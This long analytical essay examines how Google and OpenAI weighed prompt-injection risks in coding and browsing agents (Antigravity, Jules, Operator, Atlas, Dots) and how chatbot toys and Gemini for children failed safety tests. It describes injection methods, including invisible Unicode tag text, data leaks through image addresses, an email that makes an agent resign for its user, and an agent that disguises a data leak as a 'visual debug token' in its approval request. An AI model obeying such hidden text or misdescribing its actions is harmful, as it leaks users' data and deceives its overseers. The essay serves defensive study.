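Unicode, the standard that gives each written character a number, includes a set of "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters but do not appear on most screens. An attacker can use them to write a sentence in a code comment. The model still receives the characters and may treat them as an instruction. The homeowner in the kitchen example could have exposed the white text by selecting it, but a programmer who reviews every visible line of a file will still miss text written in tag characters.

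Rehberger says he first reported this weakness "back in the Bard days" (Bard was the earlier name of Google's chatbot). Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* dates the report to 22 February 2024 and says that Google accepted it as a valid bug and told the product team. Models at the time were less capable of following hidden text. Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, followed it frequently, and Rehberger called Gemini 3 "exceptional" at it. Someone who judged the risk tolerable in early 2024 may have been right, but the basis for that judgment disappeared as models got better at following hidden text, even with the same users.

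Meanwhile, the weakness carried over from one Google product to another. Jules, a programming agent, followed invisible instructions in a task description and added and ran code that its user had not requested. Rehberger reported this in May 2025. Google later moved Jules from beta to general release, and when Rehberger published his post, the problem was still unfixed as far as he could tell. Google released Antigravity three months after the post.

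A product built on Gemini doesn't have to inherit the flaw in practice, because its makers can delete the invisible characters before they reach the model. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, Rehberger's list of his August 2025 posts, includes one about Amp Code, a coding tool whose makers had fixed the problem, and one about invisible instructions in Windsurf. So Antigravity may have inherited its lack of a filter from Windsurf, while its tendency to follow invisible instructions may come from Gemini.

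A filter in the model's own service protects every product that uses the model, while separate filters work only if every product team knows it needs one. According to Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Anthropic does not intend to change its models, which leaves the filtering to companies that build on them. That division of work is defensible when the companies are separate and the model's maker has warned its customers. But Google made both Gemini and Antigravity, and could have put the filter in either.

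Google has also described the problem inconsistently. The security firm FireTail reported the weakness in the Gemini assistant on 18 September 2025. Google declined to fix it and classed it as social engineering, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*. Social engineering means tricking a person. Somebody does have to be persuaded to give the model the attacker's text, but the instruction itself deceives only the model. Perhaps different teams handled the two reports, which would help explain why a bug Google accepted in 2024 was still there for FireTail to find.

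### Google's known-issues page

Google's terms of use at launch warned that Antigravity "is known to have certain security limitations", including data exfiltration and unauthorized code execution, according to Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025). Within three days of the launch, Google also had a public page of known issues for security researchers.

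*Forced Descent* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, reproduces the text of a Google page that listed two issues in Antigravity. Hidden instructions could make the agent leak data, and they could make it run commands. The second entry covered only the settings that allow automatic commands. Google wanted researchers to report any way to make the agent run commands with automatic execution switched off. The page did not cover Antigravity's browser agent.

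Researchers who reported a listed issue could not collect a reward. The rule is sensible because dozens of people may report the same flaw in a product's first week. Willison (2025) reports in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that Google was working on fixes for the listed issues. But another researcher, P1njc70r, said that Google had marked his report of the image leak as "intended behavior". That label implies there is nothing to fix, whereas a company that plans a fix has accepted the risk only for a while. The label may only reflect the options in Google's tracking system, but it makes it hard to tell what Google had decided.

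Mindgard's report shows how a vendor can treat a different flaw as covered by its known-issues page. A file of project instructions could make the agent overwrite one of Antigravity's settings files so that an attacker's program ran every time the editor started, even after a reinstall. Mindgard reported this on 19 November. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and pointed to the known-issues page. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the page's entry on data leaks, adding "tool invocation" and "or by other means", without telling Mindgard.

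Mindgard argued that its discovery was not prompt injection, because Antigravity is designed to obey a project's instruction file. That is debatable, since a stranger may have written the file. Its stronger argument is that the attack worked with automatic execution switched off, the case in which Google had asked for reports. After Mindgard published, Google said that its product team would evaluate the flaw and decide whether to fix it.

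Even so, the page was more informative than most companies' statements. Outsiders rarely see a risk acceptance in writing, and this one had a stated boundary that they could hold Google to. In March 2026, ndevtk (2026) still quoted that boundary in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* to argue that a newly found way of running code fell outside the accepted risk. But the entries, as Mindgard quoted them, don't include who uses Antigravity or how much harm Google expected. Without those assumptions, a later team would know what Google had accepted but not when to reconsider it.

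The page was also written for researchers, although users bore the risk. Developers opening a project saw a different notice, warning that the agent might "take unsafe actions" that lead to data loss or exfiltration, and had to say whether they trusted the project's authors. Microsoft's VS Code, the editor on which Antigravity is based, stays usable if the developer says no. Mindgard found that Antigravity's agent, the product's main feature, never finished loading after that answer.

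### What Google could have known

Rehberger guessed that Antigravity's release caught Google's security team "a bit off guard". The terms of use are partial evidence against this, because they show that somebody at Google had identified the main dangers by the launch. But similar terms would suit almost any coding agent, so they do not show that anyone had looked at the specific controls missing from Windsurf's code, which Rehberger considered relatively simple to add.

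Windsurf received Rehberger's report on connected tools on 30 May 2025 and acknowledged it within days, while Mohan was still its chief executive. *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026), a post on Google's blog, names Mohan as Antigravity's lead. This doesn't establish that he knew about the report, because a chief executive may never see an individual bug report. Google already had its licence by August, when Windsurf told Rehberger that it was working on fixes.

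Google could also have learned of several Windsurf flaws from published reports. Rehberger published four posts on Windsurf that August, in the same series as three on Jules that Google had asked to see in advance. HiddenLayer published its Windsurf advisory a month before Antigravity's launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google's launch reviewers searched for known Windsurf flaws, or whether they found the flaws and accepted them.

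### The inherited flaws a year later

Google has strengthened Antigravity since then, though the public record is patchy:

| Flaw | Latest evidence | Likely state in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connected tools run without approval | Users describe approval prompts by spring 2026 | Apparently fixed |
| Page-fetching tool leaks data | Rehberger's demonstration, November 2025 | Unknown |
| Images leak data | Demonstration published in June 2026 | Possibly still present |
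| Agent decides which commands are safe | Stricter mode by March 2026, permissions picker in October | Users can restrict it; default unclear |
| Gemini follows invisible text | Google declined to fix it in September 2025; Rehberger showed it in November | No sign of a fix |

The evidence for the first row comes from users. At launch, they had no way to make the editor ask for approval before the agent used a connected tool. Later, in *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the editor asked every time and wanted to know how to stop it.

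The image leak lasted longer. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) used hidden instructions on a web page to make Antigravity send out a secret key in an image address. The agent asked for approval first, but it described the action as generating a "visual debug token" and did not show the command or the destination. The user in this demonstration had told the agent to do what the page said, which a cautious developer would avoid. Still, the user could not tell from the approval request what the agent was about to do.

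Google also added a strict mode. A reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* describes further checks in version 2.1.1, released on 22 June 2026. With strict mode on, the agent must ask before it touches certain sensitive folders, including one that ndevtk had used in his attack. CyberScoop reported that researchers at Pillar Security had found a tool that ran before strict mode could check it. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists more recent changes from Google, including the permissions picker of 12 October and, on 9 November, a request for approval before the browser agent downloads a file.

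For most of its first year, Antigravity was an imperfect example of a flaw reaching less technical users, because its customers were developers, as Windsurf's were. The main changes were Google's name and its ability to reach many more developers. The case chiefly tested whether knowledge of a flaw would pass from one company to another.

On 9 November 2026, Google launched a "Knowledge Work" version of Antigravity's interface for people in jobs such as sales, finance and law. Google said that tens of thousands of its own employees outside software engineering already used Antigravity every week. The new layout runs the same agent and keeps the connected tools, but removes the terminal and the history of code changes from the main view, according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds a Knowledge Work Layout to Its Antigravity AI App* (2026). Business and enterprise accounts cannot use it, so many of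 its users will have no company administrator to choose safer settings for them.

Google had accepted the command-execution risk for a product whose users could read the commands and switch off automatic execution. Users who pick the simpler layout, such as accountants, may lose little when the terminal is hidden, since most could not have judged the commands in it. But they also have less reason to know that they can switch off automatic execution.

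## OpenAI's browsing agents, from Operator to Dots

OpenAI widened its audience more gradually than Google, which used its Knowledge Work layout to offer an existing agent to a new group of people in one step. Between January 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI released four agents that browse the web and act for their users. In December 2026, it opened the newest, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

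All four are exposed to prompt injection, and a browsing agent is especially hard to protect because it constantly reads text written by strangers. It also needs network access to work, so a short allowlist is of little use. OpenAI knew about the weakness at every launch.

| | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Atlas (agent mode) | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2025 | July 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
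| Individual users | Pro subscribers, $200 a month | Paying subscribers, including the $20 plan | Paying subscribers, including the $20 plan | Pro subscribers, from $100 a month; $20 plan from December |
| What it reused | A GPT-4o model, later replaced by o3 | Operator's browsing and an existing research tool | Apparently ChatGPT agent; details not public | The GPT-6 Astra model and existing agent features |
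| System card | Yes, with a later addendum | Yes | None known | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| Injection tests | 23% susceptible, then 20% | Resisted 67% to 99.5%, depending on the test | No rates in OpenAI's December 2025 post | No successes in two automated tests |
| Left to the user | Watch the agent on sensitive sites, confirm purchases | Much the same, plus choosing which services to connect | Log out where possible, check confirmations, give narrow instructions | Set rules, choose apps, approve some actions |

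### Operator and ChatGPT agent

Operator was a research preview of an agent with its own browser. It viewed web pages through screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard as a person would. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes it as available only to Pro subscribers, at $200 a month.

OpenAI trained the model to resist injections and added a monitor, a separate model that paused Operator if something on the screen looked suspicious. Operator also asked for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email, and it refused banking transactions. A feature called Watch Mode required the user to supervise Operator on email and other sensitive sites.

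In May 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator's model with a version of the newer o3 and repeated its prompt-injection test. OpenAI (2025) reported that susceptibility had fallen from 23% to 20%. The product, its users, and the monitor, which OpenAI called the primary layer of defense, had not changed, so repeating the test was a reasonable response to the new model.

When Operator launched, Willison was skeptical and predicted many successful attacks once outsiders began to explore it. In the same post, he advised starting a fresh session for each task so that the agent would not still be logged in to sites from earlier tasks. This works even if the user never notices an attack, but the user has to know that sessions keep logins.

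ChatGPT agent changed much more. It combined Operator's browser with deep research, a tool for writing reports from many sources, and could also run code in a terminal and read from connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists "broader user reach" among the new risks and warns that an injection could do more harm because the agent had more tools at once. OpenAI had therefore noticed that two premises of its earlier decision had changed, the number of people exposed and the data the agent could reach.

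OpenAI added restrictions to the new agent. It turned off ChatGPT's memory, so a prompt injection could not extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user. The terminal could make only limited network requests, such as downloading images and certain datasets. Watch Mode stayed on for sensitive sites and paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

The test results were mixed. These figures show how often each model resisted attacks in the visual browser:

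| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Don't leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Don't fetch other data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was the best of the three at ignoring stray instructions, but worse than its immediate predecessor, Operator with o3, at resisting data theft. When an attack required it to find the data, it failed a third of the time, compared with a quarter for its predecessor. The tests used challenge sets, so the failure rates are higher than users would see in ordinary browsing. The tests also left out the monitors, confirmations and other safeguards around the model.

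Even so, OpenAI gave more people an agent that could reach more data and was easier to trick into leaking it. OpenAI presumably judged that the other safeguards compensated for this. But the card's discussion of prompt injection includes neither a success rate for all the safeguards working together nor a rate that would have stopped the launch.

OpenAI wrote that it might "revisit" Watch Mode, the terminal restrictions and the memory setting, which probably means it hoped to relax them. Each was a compensating control, so removing one would be a reason to reconsider the whole decision, even if the model had improved.

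### Atlas and OpenAI's case for releasing it

Atlas is a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent mode clicks and types in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to email or a bank. In a launch statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI's security chief called the agent in Atlas "ChatGPT agent", which suggests that OpenAI reused the product of that name it released in July. The security chief also called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem".

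Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI argued that a company can still reduce the danger by combining several defenses, finding new attacks before criminals do, and fixing the agent quickly, and that each improvement makes an attack more expensive.

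OpenAI trained a language model to find attacks by acting as the attacker. The model writes an injection and tries it on a simulated copy of the agent. It reads a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI hopes this will keep it ahead of outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

In one of the attacks it found, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the email while working on the task and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks of this type and gave it to every Atlas user.

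Much of this argument is sound. Nobody has eliminated phishing, and people still have good reasons to use email. David C's account of language models implies that a company that waited for a complete defense might wait forever. OpenAI also found the resignation attack in its own testing and acted on it. But the argument shows only that a company need not eliminate the risk. It gives no way to decide how much risk is too much, or whether a risk that is tolerable in a separate browser is also tolerable in one that holds the user's logins.

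Critics doubted that a browser was the right place for such an agent. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection could let attackers use the agent against its own user. Security researcher Charlie Eriksen said in the same article that ordinary browsers treat web content as untrusted by default, whereas an agent lets a page's content influence what it does.

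OpenAI says it wants people to trust the agent with their browser as they would a security-aware colleague or friend. Willison objected to this comparison at the launch because an AI system doesn't face the social consequences that a friend would for abusing that trust.

In its December post, OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent in logged-out mode, where it browses without access to their accounts, unless a task requires a login. It tells them to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Logged-out mode is the strongest of these measures because it limits what a hijacked agent can do even if the user doesn't notice the attack. But it rules out many of the jobs people want an agent for, such as dealing with their email.

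Narrow instructions help less than one might expect. In a separate account of agent design, OpenAI describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. A message told ChatGPT to extract a name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new-employee process. That request is fairly specific, and a careful user might well have written it.

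In June 2026 OpenAI rolled out Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's contact with outside systems. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* (Bonifacic, 2026) described it as meant for the small set of users who might need it. By offering it, OpenAI accepted that the same level of risk does not suit everybody.

The people who most obviously need Lockdown Mode are those an attacker would single out, such as executives with valuable secrets. A retired teacher is a less likely target, but their agent may still read a web page with an injection aimed at any agent that visits it. Such users may also be less likely to know that the setting exists, and may have nobody at work to turn it on for them.

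### Dots, and a user who isn't watching

Dots are agents that keep working on standing assignments. In one example from Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026), a dot watches the user's internet bill, reports a price rise and looks for a better deal, all while the app is closed. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects.

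OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publicly describes Dots as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". OpenAI published the card for the model on 3 September and added an appendix on Dots on 29 September, so readers can tell which tests apply to the model and which to Dots.

Some of the controls on the earlier agents did not suit Dots. Watch Mode stopped the agent when the user left, but the main attraction of Dots is that they can work while the user is away. ChatGPT agent launched without access to memory, whereas OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that Dots "learn what matters to you".

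OpenAI also wrote a confirmation policy for Dots, a set of instructions that specify when the model must stop for confirmation. It adapted Auto-review from Codex, its coding agent. In Auto-review, a second model checks certain actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Users can add Custom Rules about what their dots may do.

OpenAI relied less on the user's attention and more on software, as Anthropic had done with Cowork, but the user still has to answer when a dot asks for permission.

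OpenAI then tested the new product with two sets of automated attacks. In the first, it gave dots 500 simulated emails at a time, 166 of them malicious, and repeated this 100 times. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. In the second, an attacking model used the dot's responses to refine one email after each failure. All 2,638 valid attempts failed.

When a test records no successful attacks, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about three divided by the number of independent trials, with 95% confidence. That gives about 1 in 5,500 for the first test (3 ÷ 16,600) and about 1 in 880 for the second. The true limits are higher because attacks in the same batch or chain are not independent. Both tests also used versions of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and a different attacker might find something GPT-Red missed.

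In manual tests of Dots, attacks using hidden instructions and malicious attachments generally failed, but the testers found that dots needed to handle sensitive disclosures better and ask for confirmation more reliably. OpenAI tightened the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

Some known vulnerabilities remained, but OpenAI judged that it could release Dots because they were hard to exploit. An attacker usually had to prepare a lot, and also needed either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several services. Many of the attacks were also hard to repeat. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, based on a longer internal report and a recommendation from its safety advisers.

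Here OpenAI accepts a risk and gives its reasons, more clearly than in anything it is known to have published about Atlas. Outsiders can also check its premise. If an attack often depends on permissive instructions, the danger depends partly on how many users give them. OpenAI had warned Atlas users against broad requests, but Dots are designed to take on continuing responsibilities, which encourages such requests. The testers whose findings OpenAI cites were "highly technical", so their work can't show how often ordinary subscribers would give permissive instructions.

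The tests also measure what the dot does but not how subscribers respond to it. In the automated test with 500 emails, dots commonly held back from a suspicious request and notified or asked the user. That is good behavior, but it leaves the decision to a user who may approve too easily, as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study often did.

Dots work for long periods, which creates another problem. OpenAI tested whether they kept the permissions for one job separate from those for another. When it increased the number of jobs between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of samples flagged for overstepping rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. The violations were of moderate severity, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, and none involved a serious leak or a prompt injection. Earlier tests of shorter sessions could have missed this problem, so it was worth testing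 the new product as well as the model.

### What a 97% score means

The 97.13% figure in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) is second-hand, from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. Dots launched with a different model, GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI reports 99.79%, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These scores give the share of attack attempts that the model resisted in OpenAI's tests. A score of 97.13% means that 2.87% of the attacks succeeded, not that 2.87% of users' tasks go wrong, because most tasks contain no attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. Estimating the harm also requires knowing how many tasks people run and how many of those include an attack, and OpenAI's scores contain neither number.

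Suppose people run 10 million tasks and one in 1,000 contains an injection, which makes 10,000 attacks. A model that resists 97.13% of them lets 287 succeed, while one that resists 99.79% lets 21 succeed. Now suppose the product becomes popular and attracts more attackers, so people run 100 million tasks and one in 200 contains an injection. The better model then faces 500,000 attacks, of which 1,050 succeed. It is much safer per attack, but it does more harm in total than the weaker model did with fewer users.

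Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attack independently has a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker who sends 24 has about an even chance that at least one will work. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, the same odds would take about 330 attacks. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one message will probably resist a similar one, but an attacker who learns from failures can succeed much more often than independent attempts would, as the *BrowseSafe++* tests showed.

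The 99.79% score comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used in training. OpenAI says that training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections made that model highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks, and it continued the approach with Astra. The score therefore partly measures how well the model resists attacks from a system used to train it.

Gray Swan, an outside company, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% figure is probably the better guide to the risk from a determined attacker. Both sets of tests show a large improvement but not a complete fix.

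### Opening Dots to the $20 plan

When Dots launched, individuals needed a Pro subscription to use them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that OpenAI limited the release because Dots used a lot of computing power and because starting small would help the company and its users learn how people used them. OpenAI tried Dots with some Plus subscribers in November and opened them to all Plus subscribers on 2 December, attributing the expansion to improved efficiency. Plus costs $20 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026).

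Efficiency explains why OpenAI could serve more users, but it has no bearing on whether the September judgment about known vulnerabilities still held for them. The limited release may have produced evidence on this, such as how often people gave permissive instructions, but OpenAI is not known to have published any.

The agents' access grew at the same time. Ortiz reports that Plus users in the US can now approve purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet, and that Dots can sign in to websites using a password manager. Keverenge adds that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, which would let strangers send them text directly. OpenAI's test with malicious emails is relevant to that danger, but a hijacked agent can do more damage if it can sign in to more accounts.

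In December, the number of people exposed changed, and so did the reward for writing an attack. A defender of OpenAI could fairly argue that the users were not of a new kind, because people on the $20 plan had been able to use ChatGPT agent since 2025 and a higher price doesn't select for technical skill.

The objections to these products amount to a complaint that OpenAI kept acknowledging the same weakness while giving its agents more users and more access. The company also repeatedly tested its models, added new defenses and greatly reduced the success rate of known attacks, so the complaint is too harsh if it implies that OpenAI did nothing else.

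But a test measures only how often an attack works. To reconsider the risk, a company must ask whether that rate is acceptable given the product's users, data and controls, and be willing to decide that it isn't. OpenAI did some of this for ChatGPT agent, when it restricted the product because of its wider reach, and more of it for Dots in September, when it explained why it would release them with known vulnerabilities. For the December expansion, the public evidence shows only that the model was cheaper to run and that more people were allowed to use it.

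## General chatbots in products for children

OpenAI makes both Dots and the model inside them, so it can change either one when a test goes badly. It also sells access to its models to customers who build their own products, including toys. A model's weaknesses carry over into new products, as happened when Google built programming tools on Gemini, which follows instructions hidden in invisible text. But a child's toy can go wrong just because the child keeps talking to it, without anyone planting a malicious file.

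### Three talking toys

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of toys with chatbots inside. The group bought four toys, but one could not hold an internet connection. The other three were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to the xAI chatbot of that name); and Miko 3, a small robot with a screen. Curio sells its rocket for ages 3 to 12, and Miko sells its robot for ages 5 to 10. FoloToy gave no age range for the bear.

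The researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects, drugs, sex and violence. They asked at the start of a conversation and again during conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because they knew a chatbot's safeguards often fail later on, especially when the user approaches a subject gradually.

| Toy | Model | Early in a conversation | In longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject | Discussed sex in explicit detail |
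| Curio's Grok | Unclear; Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity | Mostly declined or changed the subject | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | Unclear | Usually suggested asking a grown-up | Kept almost nothing from one question to the next |

Kumma had the weakest safeguards from the start. It told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes advised them to ask an adult. One of the longer conversations began with a children's cartoon and innocent ideas for a date. When the researcher introduced a sexual term, Kumma explained it at length. In other conversations, it raised sexual topics the researcher had not mentioned.

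The testers were adults, and some were persistent. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. The toys also sometimes answered the same question differently. The tests therefore show that Kumma could produce this material, but not how often a child would hear it.

### A weakness that OpenAI had described

OpenAI had publicly described this kind of failure eleven weeks earlier. Its 26 August statement, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), concerns people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis. In a passage that Murray and colleagues quote, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." The company was under intense scrutiny at the time over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

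OpenAI described the weakness as one in the model's training. Any product built on the model has that same training, but it may not have the safeguards built into the ChatGPT app. Kumma ran on an OpenAI model and failed in the way OpenAI had described, so it probably inherited the weakness.

Two other results complicate this explanation. Kumma's owners could switch it to other models, and it gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running one from the French company Mistral, so the bear's poor safeguards were not limited to OpenAI's technology. Curio's rocket also apparently relied on OpenAI to some extent, yet its safeguards kept working in long conversations. The model may have made the failure likely, but whether it happened seems to have depended on what the toy maker added.

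Miko 3 avoided the problem because it did not remember earlier questions, so a user could not lead it gradually toward a forbidden subject. But a robot that cannot remember a child's favorite color is a duller companion, so a company that sells companionship has a reason to avoid this solution.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI warned toy makers to test long conversations. FoloToy could have read OpenAI's public statement, but it was about people in distress using ChatGPT, and a toy maker had little reason to look there for a defect in its bear. When PIRG asked OpenAI about toys, the company pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to age-inappropriate content. It also said that it gives developers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. FoloToy could have read the policies, tried the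 bear for five minutes and concluded that it complied.

OpenAI's fixes did not automatically reach the toys either. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described an update to ChatGPT's default model, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. But FoloToy's product page was still advertising GPT-4o in early November, and improving one model does not change a toy that runs on an older one. The 95% figure also comes from conversations about mental health, so it is poor evidence of how the model would respond to a five-year-old asking for matches.

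In 2026 OpenAI reported further progress with what it calls safety summaries, which carry safety information forward so that ChatGPT can recognize risks that build up over time. Safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. OpenAI presented this as work on ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether products that other companies build on its models have the same protection.

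### The suspension and what followed

Within days of PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*, but then paused sales of all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit.

AFP checked FoloToy's website soon after the pause and found the bear available again at the same price. The site now listed the chatbot as coming from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI could stop FoloToy from using its model, but it could not take the bear off the market. The new supplier also has no access to whatever OpenAI's monitoring had recorded about Kumma.

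PIRG tested Kumma again in December 2025 and found that it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual practices, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension.

The improvement lasted. PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even during longer chats. A different model, FoloToy's own filters or both may explain the improvement. Either way, a toy maker can control the weakness well enough to pass a test that its product failed badly a year earlier.

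Two other toys failed in 2026, and the safety filters in both became less reliable as conversations went on. The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to strike a match. Alilo markets its Smart AI Bunny for children as young as 3, but the toy gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to find bleach, batteries and knives.

The bunny had also given sexually explicit answers in 2025. That December, Alilo said it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review". A year later, PIRG concluded that whatever Alilo had done was insufficient. The company may have tried to fix the flaw and failed, or tested its fix only in short conversations. Either way, Alilo knew about the flaw, and the bunny was still on sale.

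### One rule for ChatGPT and another for toys

OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT and requires parental consent for those aged 13 to 18. It told Murray and colleagues that the ban covers all its services. Yet it lets other companies put its models into products for much younger children if they follow its usage policies. Perplexity also bars under-13s, but Curio lists it among the companies that may receive information from children who use its toys. According to *AI is not a Toy*, a campaign page by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, most of the models in AI toys come from companies that keep under-13s off their own platforms.

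Mattel, the maker of Barbie, took a more cautious approach after announcing a partnership with OpenAI in 2025. The partnership's first products would not be for children under 13, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

The two rules may be consistent. ChatGPT will discuss almost anything, but a toy maker can limit the same model to stories and games. The result could be safer for a small child than ChatGPT, and how Curio's rocket performed suggests that such limits can work. On this view, OpenAI bars children from ChatGPT because of what that product does, and other products that use the model should be judged separately.

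This defense depends on somebody making the separate judgment, and it is not clear who does. A proper assessment needs facts from both companies. OpenAI knows how its model behaves in long conversations and can monitor how customers use it. FoloToy knows what instructions it gave the bear, what filters it added and who buys the toy. OpenAI's policies make the developer responsible for children's safety, but PIRG could not establish whether developers must use OpenAI's detection tools, or whether they do. Parents know less than either company. They would have had to read the privacy policy to learn that OpenAI had anything to do with Curio's toy.

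PIRG finally brought the facts about Kumma together after buying the bear as an ordinary customer. OpenAI acted quickly once PIRG had published, but outside testers can't examine every toy. Murray and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,500 AI toy companies operating in China alone. Demand is growing too. In a December 2025 survey of 1,004 American parents of children aged 8 and under, 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one (CapRadio, 2026).

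PIRG advises parents to try a toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child, because 15 minutes is not enough to see whether its safeguards keep working. This is good advice, but it asks parents to find a fault the toy's maker missed or ignored, and it assumes they will know what to ask. The makers of Cowork and Dots could at least hope that the user would notice something odd and stop the agent, but a three-year-old who hears a toy bear explain where the knives are has no reason to think anything is wrong.

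### Gemini for under-13s

Google makes the Gemini models and runs the children's version of the Gemini chatbot, so one company holds the record that was split between OpenAI and FoloToy. Parents can turn the chatbot on for a child under 13 through Family Link, Google's app for supervising children's accounts. *Gemini Under 13*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, describes the chatbot as the first major one intended for that age group.

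Google did change the product for its new users. It added filters for inappropriate content, and it does not use children's conversations to improve its AI. The chatbot does not remember past conversations, refuses to play a character, and tells children clearly that it is a computer and not a friend. It does better on this last point than the toys. Kumma introduced itself as the user's best AI friend, and Miko 3 sometimes discouraged testers from leaving.

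In September 2025, Common Sense Media rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "High Risk" despite their added filters (*Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters*, 2025). Its main objection was that both products appeared to be the adult chatbot with extra safety features. Robbie Torney, who leads the organization's work on AI, argued that a safe product for children must start from their needs and development.

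The tests partly support this objection. The chatbot's answers averaged a reading level between tenth and eleventh grade in American schools, typical of students aged about 16, and only a quarter were below eighth-grade level. The filters worked inconsistently. The chatbot refused to tell a child where to get caffeine or to write a story about a monster chasing a girl, but it gave child test accounts specific instructions for obtaining illegal drugs. The testers say they found such material easily, without tricks. In one case, the chatbot refused to describe a fatal injury graphically, then suggested that the user focus on "sensory details" and produced the description when the user agreed.

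Common Sense Media traces several of these failures to the chatbot's poor memory, which the organization considers a side effect of protecting children's privacy. Google knows a child's age from the supervised account, but the chatbot does not appear to use it, so a 5-year-old and a 12-year-old get the same answers. It can also lose track of what a child wrote earlier in the same chat. Testers who had mentioned hurting themselves could still get information about dangerous medicines and household chemicals.

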